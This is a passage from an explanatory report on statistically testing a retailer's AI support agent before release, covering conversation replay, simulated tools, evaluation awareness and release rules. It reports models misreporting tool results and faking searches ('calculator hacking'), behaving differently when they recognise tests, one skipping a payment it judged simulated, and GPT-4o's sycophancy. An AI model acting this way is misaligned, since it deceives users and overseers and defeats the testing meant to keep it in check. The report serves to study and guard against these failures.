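| Stating as fact what its own reasoning indicates is untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

This score depends mostly on common kinds of misbehaviour. Replay gained a large advantage by correctly predicting that GPT-5.4 would misreport tool results three times as often as GPT-5.2, but it lost about as much by wrongly predicting fewer invented facts. Most of the remaining difference came from calculator hacking, and without it the two methods would have scored almost the same.

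The forecast of no change did well partly because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many of the 20 categories. Replay was more accurate than that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. Replay is still useful to a company that wants to know whether an update will make something worse, because a forecast of no change can't show that. But replay can also raise false alarms about behaviour that will stay the same.

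### Where the largest errors came from

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had done a search. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found afterwards that an audit of replayed conversations would have exposed it before that release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common fault. For GPT-5.4, the forecast from replayed conversations was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

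A forecast can be wrong because customers' requests have changed since the old conversations, or because the test conditions differ from live service. The researchers separated these causes by also running GPT-5.4 on openings from its own live traffic:

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{live rate}}=\frac{\text{rate on GPT-5.2's traffic}}{\text{rate on GPT-5.4's traffic}}\times\frac{\text{rate on GPT-5.4's traffic}}{\text{live rate}}$$

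The rates on the two sets of traffic come from replays of GPT-5.4 under the same test conditions, so their ratio measures the effect of changed traffic. The other ratio compares replayed and live replies to the same traffic, so it measures the effect of the test conditions. With perfect test conditions, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the conditions therefore account for a factor of at least 21/2.5, or about 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's software, a fault they have since corrected.

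The retailer can use the same check before it tests a new agent. Suppose its current agent misstates policy in 0.40 percent of live conversations but only 0.25 percent of replayed ones. The replay is missing more than a third of the errors, and the retailer should try to find out why. If it can't, it can multiply the new agent's replayed rate by 0.40/0.25, or 1.6. A replayed rate of 0.30 percent would give an estimated live rate of 0.48 percent, barely within the limit. This correction assumes that the replay misses the same share of both agents' errors, which is doubtful if they use their tools differently.

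### Replaying other people's conversations

Outside researchers have no access to ChatGPT's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right 63.9 percent of the time about which of two models would misbehave less often.

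That average is surprisingly good for conversations two or three years old, but the errors varied widely between kinds of misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds most closely connected with tools and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished the work, as for the others. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had no more than two user messages, and 3 percent consisted only of a greeting.

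Public chats such as WildChat's are a poor substitute for a retailer's own traffic, because much of its agent's work is looking up and changing orders, and WildChat's users had no orders. The retailer might use public chats to compare how often two language models say something offensive, but not to measure how often either would refund the wrong order.

### What replay can show a retailer

The replay produces a failure rate per reply, but the retailer's limits are per conversation. If a conversation contains six replies from the agent on average and a share $q$ of replies misstates policy, at most $6q$ of conversations contain such an error. To keep that below 0.5 percent, $q$ must be below about 1 in 1,200. Showing this takes about 3,600 replies without an error. That is about as many replies as 598 complete conversations contain, so replay doesn't reduce the amount of testing.

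It also doesn't help with the rarest failures. The limit for unauthorised refunds and disclosures is 1 in 100,000 conversations, or 1 in 600,000 replies. OpenAI says its own experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

A bigger problem is that each opening includes what the old agent said and did. Suppose the agent has to confirm a customer's identity before it discusses an order, and the old agent had usually done this by the third message. A new agent that never checks identity would pass every replay that starts after the check, and fail only the few that start when the check is due. The openings also include the old agent's mistakes. If it wrongly promised a refund and the customer replied "yes please", the replay tests whether the new agent notices the mistake, not how often it would make such a promise itself.

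The old agent also influenced who stayed in the conversation. If it was slow to understand confused customers, many of them will have closed the window after two messages, and the later parts of the recorded conversations will come mostly from people who were easy to help. The new agent may keep confused customers talking longer, and would then face conversations that the old records don't contain.

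Replay normally stops after the new agent's first reply because the customer's next recorded message answers the old agent. If the old agent asked for an order number, that message might be "48213", which makes no sense if the new agent has asked whether the customer wants a refund or a replacement. Williams and colleagues found in early experiments that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts. But the failures they tracked appear within a single reply, whereas an agent may mishandle a return in ways that only show over several messages.

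The retailer can let a simulated customer take over after the opening of the real conversation, but the test then has the faults of simulated customers, such as the lack of resistance that Chen found in the matchmaking chats.

A retailer with no earlier AI can start test conversations with openings from its human agents' transcripts. The new agent will then treat the human agent's messages as its own earlier replies, and may copy their tone or rely on promises it can't keep. Openings that end with the customer's first message avoid this, but they test only the agent's first reply. Old conversations, whether with an earlier AI or with human agents, will also contain few requests for things that only the new agent can do, such as redirecting a parcel already on its way.

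Despite these limits, replay is an easy way to find out how the new agent responds to messages from real customers, such as "lamp is broken" and "thats no good". Because replay produces only one new reply, it works best alongside tests in which a simulated customer holds a complete conversation with the agent.

### Tools that answer as the real ones would

An agent's next action often depends on what a tool returns, and a replay can't simply connect the agent to the live tools. In March, the order system showed that the lamp had arrived three weeks earlier. By June, it shows that the customer has already been refunded. If the agent uses the live payment tool, it may issue a second refund with real money.

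One solution is a simulated tool, in which another language model reads the agent's request and writes what the real tool might return. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to the company's coding agent, Codex. They chose coding because one task can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and outside services. They gave a judging model the opening of each task with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would pick the simulated ending 50 percent of the time.

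With a basic tool simulator, the judge chose the simulated ending only 11.6 percent of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator four kinds of additional material, each of which helped, and with all four the figure rose to 49.5 percent. All four have equivalents at the retailer:

| What OpenAI added | Equivalent at the retailer |
|---|---|
| The original task record, with the results the tools returned | The order details that the old agent saw |
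| A working copy of the code as it was at the time | A copy of the order database from the same day |
| A searchable collection of past tool requests and answers | Past answers from the payment and courier systems, including error messages |
| Permission to read live services but not change them | Parcel tracking that the agent can consult but not alter |

A result near 50 percent could also mean that the judge was bad at recognising simulations. But the same kind of judge had recognised 88 percent of the basic simulations, so it could detect poor ones. The researchers had also improved the judge's instructions as they improved the simulator's. As a further check, they reran GPT-5.4 on its own past tasks, and it misbehaved about as often as it had originally.

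The match was less close with a newer model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks in which the judge, this time GPT-5.6 Sol, chose the simulated ending 42.6 percent of the time. A company therefore has to remeasure the realism of its simulated tools when the agent or the judge changes.

A simulated tool can also return a plausible but wrong result. Suppose the agent asks for a refund on an order that the retailer has already refunded. The real payment system might pay again, while a language model simulating it might return "refund already issued" and hide the fault. The retailer can avoid this by running its own refund and order programs on a copy of the database, and simulating only the services it can't copy, such as the courier's. OpenAI's simulator similarly ran commands on a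 copy of the code and returned the actual results.

### Records with mistakes in them

Test data is often tidier than live data. An invented database tends to leave out customers who have two accounts under different email addresses, and parcels marked as delivered that never arrived. Test tools also tend to answer at once, while a courier's live system can be slow or go down.

Such faults can determine whether an agent passes. Suppose 2 percent of live lookups time out and an agent makes four lookups in a typical conversation. Then $1-0.98^4$, or about 7.8 percent, of conversations contain at least one timeout. If the agent guesses the answer and misstates policy in a tenth of those, timeouts alone cause errors in about 0.8 percent of all conversations, which is above the retailer's limit of 0.5 percent. A test in which tools never fail would miss all of these errors.

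For the same reason, Williams and colleagues had the simulator reproduce failures from the original record. They note that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. The retailer can count the timeouts, missing records and contradictory records in its logs and include them in the test at the same rates.

The best source of realistic records is a copy of the live database with the customers' details replaced. The replacements have to match across the conversations and the database. If the conversation now comes from "Ada Okafor" but the order is still under the customer's real name, the agent will correctly refuse to discuss the order, and the grader may record a failure. The copy should keep the misspelt street names and duplicate accounts, which an engineer might otherwise clean up.

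The test environment's clock, stock levels and returns policy must also match the date of the original conversation, unless the retailer wants to test the agent under a new policy. A customer who wrote on 3 March about a kettle delivered on 12 February was well within the 30 days allowed for returns. If the agent takes today's date from a clock set to June, it will refuse the return and be marked wrong because of an error in the test. If the retailer does test a new policy, it also has to work out the correct outcomes again.

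### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

Unrealistic records and tools can lead the model to recognize that it is being tested, and it might then behave better than it would with customers. Such recognition is called evaluation awareness, whether or not the model states it.

Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 recognized that it was being tested. They gave complete records to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from live use or a test. They also searched the reasoning the model writes before its replies for statements that it was being evaluated, and for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it.

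| Measure | Live traffic | Replayed conversations | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model identifies the record as a test when asked | 5.38 percent | 5.12 percent | 98.9 to 100 percent |
| Reasoning states that it is being evaluated | 0.018 percent | 0.007 percent | 0 to 26.8 percent |
| Reasoning considers grading or monitoring | 0.12 percent | 0.076 percent | 0.84 to 76.0 percent |

Replayed conversations were close to live traffic on all three measures. The ordinary tests were easy to recognise because they contained exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". None of them was a customer-service test, so the figure of nearly 100 percent may not apply to a simulated complaint about a lamp. But simulated customers behave differently from real ones, and a capable model may well detect this, as a program did in the telecommunications chats.

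A model can also recognise a test when asked without thinking about it unprompted. When GPT-5.2 worked on problems from a school mathematics competition, it never stated in its reasoning that it was undergoing an alignment evaluation, and it considered grading or monitoring in only 1.5 percent of the records. The copy, when asked, identified 99.9 percent of the records as tests.

Newer models more often mention in their reasoning that they might be in a test, even in replays. In OpenAI's replay of coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra showed this evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8 percent. The rate in the original traffic, which came from several models, was 0.76 percent. In separate tests of deception and sabotage, the evaluation company Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1 to 50.6 percent of Astra's samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo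 therefore regarded the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as weak evidence about the model.

Counting a model's statements that it is being tested doesn't reliably measure whether it recognizes tests. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared six open models' statements with a signal in their internal activity that distinguishes tests from ordinary use. The prompt-by-prompt correlation between the two never exceeded 0.19. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to write in a slightly different style during tests. When they removed every mention of a test from one model's reasoning, a seven-percentage-point difference in style remained.

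### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Much of the evidence comes from steering, in which researchers strengthen or weaken a pattern in a model's internal activity while it writes. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* (2025) used steering on several open models and found that awareness of a test significantly affected how safely they behaved, though the effect varied by model. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed patterns connected with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

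These experiments may exaggerate the effect of awareness, because suppressing awareness can make a model less safe for reasons that have little to do with awareness. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found the 5,000 neurons in the open model QwQ-32B whose activity changed most when its reasoning mentioned a test. When they held these neurons at their ordinary level, the mentions almost disappeared and the model refused fewer harmful requests. But it also refused less often in replies that mentioned no test, and the loss of the mentions explained only 4 to 10 percent of the fall in refusals. About half of the fall came directly from the change to the neurons, which also make the model more likely to refuse.

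Another approach is to change what the model reads. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave 200 harmful requests to 35 open models with different introductions. The models complied with 18.0 percent of the plain requests, 13.2 percent when the introduction said that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2 percent when it said that the situation was real. The lower rate with the grader introduction could mean that models behave better when they expect a test, but both introductions may simply have made the request seem more serious.

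A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined cases in which Qwen3-32B said that it was being tested. When it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied with harmful requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it thought the user was testing its limits. In a simulated shop described in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". A retailer that saw this in a test might decide not to release an agent that would have paid real customers.

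Heidari and colleagues call the evidence on whether test awareness changes a model's behavior mixed. They cite one study that found little effect on open reasoning models and another in which stated awareness made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests much more often than its earlier models, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

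### How much recognition could hide in a support test

Most of these experiments measured whether models refused harmful requests or deceived their developers, but many of a support agent's failures are different. If the agent's search brings up last year's returns policy, knowing that it is being tested won't give the agent the current one. That knowledge might make it check more carefully, but an error in the test's records or tools is likely to distort the retailer's results more.

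Whether the agent recognizes a test matters more when it has to resist a customer. Models often treat a request as a possible test when, for example, someone claims to be a manager and asks for a refund to a new card. If the agent refuses because it recognizes the test, it may still pay a real fraudster who writes more naturally.

The retailer can calculate how much recognition could be hiding. Suppose the agent recognises a share $a$ of the test conversations and never fails in those, but recognises none of its live conversations. If the recognised conversations would otherwise have had the same failure rate as the rest, a measured rate $\hat p$ corresponds to a live rate of

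$$\frac{\hat p}{1-a}$$

Suppose the agent makes wrong statements of policy in 0.3 percent of tests. If it recognised a tenth of the tests, the live rate would be at most 0.33 percent. If it recognised half, the live rate could be as high as 0.6 percent, which is over the limit. If it recognised 99 percent, the live rate could be as high as 30 percent, and the test alone would be almost useless as evidence. These are worst cases, because recognition only partly changed behaviour in the experiments, but $a$, the share of tests the agent recognises, may be higher than its stated reasoning suggests.

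A simple check is to remove the conversations in which the agent mentions being tested and recalculate the failure rate. When OpenAI did this with its coding replays, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53 percent fewer in the full set. The conversations in which Astra mentioned being tested therefore don't explain its better result, although it might have done better because it recognized tests without saying so.

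The retailer can also mix test records with live ones and ask a language model to pick out the tests. If it succeeds, the reasons it gives will show what to fix, such as an email address at "example.com" or an order numbered 12345. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that a model's awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. A request to refund 400 identical toasters will therefore look like a test even if every address in the database is real.

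## From test results to release

Testing gives the retailer an upper bound on the rate of each kind of failure. To turn those bounds into a release decision, the retailer needs limits and a rule that it chose before seeing any results. Even then, the safest release is a small one, because live customers can expose mistakes in the test itself.

### Setting the tolerable rates

A tolerable rate can start from money. If the company handles $V$ conversations a month, one failure of a given kind costs it $L$, and it will accept a monthly loss of $B$ from such failures, the tolerable rate is

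$$p=\frac{B}{VL}$$

With invented costs, this gives the retailer's three limits:

| Severity class | Cost of one failure | Accepted monthly loss | Tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful answer | $4 | $40,000 | 5 percent |
| Wrong statement of policy | $8 | $8,000 | 0.5 percent |
| Unauthorised refund or disclosure | $10,000 | $20,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The $8 figure rests on the assumption that one policy error in a hundred leads to an award like Jake Moffatt's. The formula includes only what the company pays. If the agent wrongly tells a customer it is too late to return a kettle and the customer believes it, the retailer saves the price of the kettle. The retailer therefore needs a second limit that doesn't depend on complaints.

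A company can base the limit on the error rate of its human staff. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, suggests that an AI that takes over human work should do it at least as well. If the retailer's staff misstate policy in 0.3 percent of conversations, an agent that does so in 0.5 percent makes the service worse, even if the company can tolerate the errors. Lowering the limit to 0.3 percent raises the number of error-free test conversations needed from 598 to 998.

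The staff's error rate is hard to measure. If people read 1,000 transcripts and find three errors, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.9 percent. Staff may also get harder requests than the agent will, so the retailer should compare staff and agent on the same types of request. Even at the same error rate, the agent can do more harm, because an agent with last month's returns policy misleads everyone who asks about it, while an employee who misremembers the policy misleads only their own customers.

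### Writing the rule down first

IMDA advises companies to set their limits before testing so that they can't adjust the limits to fit the results. It lets companies revise a limit afterwards if they document the reason, such as a new safeguard.

Loosening a limit after a test can make the test meaningless, though tightening it is harmless. Suppose the retailer finds one policy error in 598 conversations, which gives an upper bound of 0.79 percent on the error rate. If it then raises its limit to 0.8 percent, it passes an agent that failed under the original limit. A new safeguard might justify the looser limit, but it also changes the product, so the retailer should run a new test with the safeguard in place.

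The retailer's rule might say that it will release the agent only if:

- at most 10 of 336 conversations contain an unhelpful answer;
- none of 598 conversations contains a wrong statement of policy;
- the agent attempts no unauthorised refund in 3,688 conversations, and the payment program blocks all 368 attempts that testers invent;
- engineers confirm that the agent can open only the signed-in customer's records.

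Failing any one condition blocks release, even if the results on the others are good. The rule should also name the grader, define each failure and specify how many attempts the agent gets. It must specify how to handle test conversations that break down because of a fault in the test, or testers may be tempted to discard the agent's failures as test faults.

Vetoes make it harder for a good agent to pass. If an agent has a 90 percent chance of meeting each of three conditions, and the results are independent, it has a 73 percent chance of meeting all three. An agent that misses a condition isn't necessarily bad, so the retailer can run a larger test, or release the agent only for a type of request, such as order tracking, where its results meet the limits on their own.

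### How an average hides the worse failure

Suppose the retailer knows the true failure rates of two versions of its agent:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with an unhelpful answer | 4 percent | 2 percent |
| Conversations with an unauthorised refund | 0.001 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Success rate | 96.0 percent | 97.9 percent |
| Unhelpful answers a month | 8,000 | 4,000 |
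| Unauthorised refunds a month | 2 | 200 |

Version B has the higher success rate because it gives 4,000 fewer unhelpful answers, but it makes a hundred times as many unauthorised refunds as the retailer allows.

Weighting the failures by their cost solves this only if the costs are right. At $4 per unhelpful answer and $10,000 per unauthorised refund, version A costs $52,000 a month and version B about $2 million. But if someone decides that an unauthorised refund is only ten times as bad as an unhelpful answer, version B looks better again. A veto doesn't depend on that judgement once the limit is set. But it would also reject a version that made three unauthorised refunds a month instead of two and halved the unhelpful answers, which might be a good trade.

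IMDA recommends vetoes, which it calls "hard-gates", for severe or irreversible harm. For content such as terrorist material, it sets the limit at zero failures in the test but acknowledges that the system may still produce such content in rare cases. IMDA also describes Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, which combines the two approaches. Its default pass mark is 95 percent safe responses, which would allow 80 unsafe ones if an agency ran all 1,600 Litmus prompts. But a single failure in a high-stakes case, such as harmful specialised advice, requires investigation whatever the overall score.

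### Trying the agent on live traffic

In shadow running, the new agent receives a copy of each live message and writes a reply that no customer sees. The existing agent or a staff member answers the customer, and the software blocks any changes the new agent tries to make. Shadow running uses current requests, records and tool failures, so it avoids the outdated data that can spoil a replay. But like a replay, it tests only one reply at a time.

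A limited release, often called a canary release, lets the new agent serve a small share of customers. The retailer should choose them at random, because customers who write on a quiet Tuesday morning may be easier to help. One percent of a month's traffic is 2,000 conversations. If none contains a wrong statement of policy, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15 percent on the rate of such errors. This is better evidence than the same result from simulated customers, because the people, tools and records are real. Somebody has to grade the conversations, which would take about 67 hours at two minutes each.

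A limited release is much less informative about the rarest failures. The last column of the table assumes an agent that makes unauthorised refunds in 1 conversation in 10,000, ten times the retailer's limit:

| Share of a month's traffic | Conversations | Upper bound if clean | Chance of at least one unauthorised refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2,000 | 0.15 percent | 18 percent |
| 10 percent | 20,000 | 0.015 percent | 86 percent |
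| 100 percent | 200,000 | 0.0015 percent | over 99 percent |

Even a month with every customer and no failures would give a bound of 1.5 in 100,000, which is above the limit. The retailer therefore can't use a limited release in place of refund limits in code.

If failures rise during the release, the cause may be a change in the customers rather than the agent, such as the start of the Christmas rush. A randomised comparison, or A/B test, rules this out by assigning customers at random to the old or new agent over the same period. The retailer should randomise by customer rather than by conversation, so that someone who writes twice gets the same agent.

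Suppose the retailer knows from long experience that the old agent misstates policy in 0.5 percent of conversations, and it wants an 80 percent chance of noticing if the new one does so in 1 percent. With $p_0$ for the old rate and $p_1$ for the new one, the number of conversations needed is about

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

or 1,600, which takes 24 days at 1 percent of traffic. The retailer would withdraw the new agent if 13 or more of those conversations contained an error. An agent no worse than the old one would trigger that rule about 6 percent of the time. If the retailer also has to measure the old agent's rate during the comparison, it needs about 3,700 conversations with each agent, or eight weeks at 1 percent of traffic for each.

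### Customers as test subjects

Customers in a limited release become test subjects, usually without knowing it. The research firm Forrester recommends testing with volunteers first, and accepts a limited release to other customers when that isn't possible. It warns, though, that volunteers may be more eager than ordinary customers, which would bias the results.

A limited release experiments on fewer customers than a full one. If the new agent misstates policy in 1 percent of conversations, releasing it to 1 percent of customers produces 20 wrong statements in a month instead of 2,000. That is a good reason not to release to everyone at once, but it doesn't justify skipping further testing. A company that could have found the same error with simulated customers has no excuse for finding it with real ones. Forrester reports a number of calls about organisations that had launched agents without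 any testing. Among recent public failures, it mentions a Washington State hotline whose Spanish option spoke English with a Spanish accent, which a single test call would have revealed.

Safeguards can reduce the harm to the customers who remain exposed. The retailer can tell them they are talking to an AI, let them switch to a person at any point, and leave product safety questions to its staff. It can switch back to the old agent as soon as anyone finds an unauthorised refund. People will already be reading the conversations, so they can contact each customer who got a wrong answer and honour what the agent promised, which Air Canada refused to do for Moffatt.

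### When customers like the failure

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through testing. The model generally did well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the experts' unease and released the model.

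The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it began a rollback to the old version that took about a day.

A larger A/B test of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped, because the test measured whether users liked the replies, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had also begun to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, which have the same weakness. Its early view was that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. The retailer could make the same mistake with an agent that grants every refund request. Customers would rate it highly, so it would do well in an A/B test of satisfaction scores.

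OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and block releases over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let interested users try a model before release.

Giving experts' impressions this much weight is sensible, but it can undermine a rule fixed in advance, because managers could heed the experts only when it suited them. The retailer can address this by giving the experts a defined role in the rule. For example, any of five named reviewers could delay the release until someone has designed and run a test for their concern.

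### How much evidence survives a change

OpenAI had tested many of the changes in the GPT-4o update separately, and each of the main improvements had looked beneficial. OpenAI suspects that the harm came from combining them, an effect that separate tests can't reveal.

Some old evidence still applies when the retailer changes its agent's model, instructions or tools. The scenarios and traffic shares remain valid because they describe the retailer's customers. Tests of the program that limits refunds remain valid as long as nobody has changed that program. The old failure rate can rarely be reused, because the retailer can seldom be sure enough that a new model or a rewritten instruction did not make the agent worse.

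IMDA recommends repeating the same tests after a significant change, such as a new model, new instructions or a new connection to another system, and running a smaller subset for routine reviews. Repeating the same scenarios helps the retailer find what the change broke, because it can compare the two versions one scenario at a time. But to show that the failure rate is below the limit, the retailer needs scenarios that engineers haven't already used to fix the agent.

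It can save some work if a change affects only part of the traffic. Suppose the retailer adds a tool for exchanges that only the 25 percent of conversations about returns can use. Earlier tests of the other 75 percent gave an upper bound of 0.3 percent for policy errors. To keep the overall rate within 0.5 percent, the rate $x$ for returns must satisfy

$$0.75(0.3)+0.25x\le 0.5$$

so $x$ can be at most 1.1 percent. If the retailer allows a 2.5 percent risk of error for each bound, it needs 334 clean conversations about returns instead of 598 about everything. This works only if the other conversations really are unchanged. In many agents, the model reads a description of every tool before every conversation, so a new tool for returns changes what it reads when a customer asks about a lost parcel. The retailer would have to send returns to a separate agent, or test everything again.

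A company that rents its model may not control when the model changes. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. If the retailer's supplier updated its model that often, the retailer would have to repeat its release test every two or three months. The retailer should therefore ask for a version that stays fixed until it has tested the next one.

### What official guidance asks for

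IMDA gives more specific numbers than most official guidance. It recommends at least 30 to 50 test prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wide one, with more unusual cases where the risk is higher. The table shows what a clean result of various sizes would prove, assuming independent and representative conversations:

| Clean test conversations | Upper bound | Failures a month that the result can't rule out |
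|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5 percent | 19,000 |
| 50 | 5.8 percent | 11,600 |
| 200 | 1.5 percent | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 percent | 600 |

Two hundred prompts are enough to test the retailer's limit on unhelpful answers but not its limit on policy errors. But the recommendation is 200 prompts per topic, so a retailer with five types of request might write 1,000 in total. That would be enough for policy errors too if the retailer divided the prompts among the five types in proportion to its traffic.

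In a guest article in IMDA's report on Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, a testing company's co-founder says that detecting a failure rate of 0.01 percent with 99.99 percent confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts. That figure is too low. The correct number is $\ln 0.0001/\ln 0.9999$, or about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing such a failure at least once is only 63 percent.

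In that pilot (AI Verify Foundation, 2025), 16 specialist firms tested 17 AI applications, five of them for customers or the public. Most of the firms used a few hundred test cases, partly because they had spent so much time deciding what to test. Thirteen of the 17 pairs of companies and testers had trouble finding or generating suitable test data. The organisers didn't ask for the test results, so the pilot shows what companies do but not whether a few hundred cases were enough. The pilot became a permanent programme, the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), in July 2025.

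In the United States, NIST has focused more on uncertainty. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend stating the statistical model behind a score. They use one that estimates how hard each question is and separates that variation from other sources. On results from 22 language models, it often measured uncertainty more precisely than the usual methods. A summary by Future Ethics stresses the report's distinction between accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and accuracy on similar questions outside it. The retailer needs the second kind, but the report's benchmarks tested general knowledge and reasoning, not conversations with customers.

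NIST released its guidance on running such tests, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, as a draft and accepted comments until 31 March 2026. In August it published another draft that may suit the retailer better. According to ANSI (2026), the US standards body, this draft proposes a four-stage method for organisations to design their own tests, including tests of agents. Singapore AISI (2026), the country's AI safety institute, published a guide to good practice in July, but it does not cover testing agents or interpreting results.

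International standards and European law leave sample sizes and thresholds to the company. ISO/IEC 42001, which IMDA used as a reference, covers how an organisation manages its AI and sets no sample size for a support agent. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them against measures and probabilistic thresholds chosen beforehand. High-risk uses include deciding who qualifies for credit or public benefits. Ordinary retail support is not high-risk, and the main duty there is to tell customers they are dealing with an AI.

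Suppliers' tools make it easy to run many tests, but even many tests can leave much untested. Salesforce's *Trust Your Agents*, a training page for an older version of its agent builder, says the company's Testing Center can use AI to generate "hundreds of dynamic interactions" and check which actions the agent chooses. One test can contain up to 1,000 cases, and a company can run ten tests in ten hours. At that rate, the 300,000 conversations needed for the rarest failures would take 12.5 days. But each case is a single customer message, so the tool as described can't test longer conversations.
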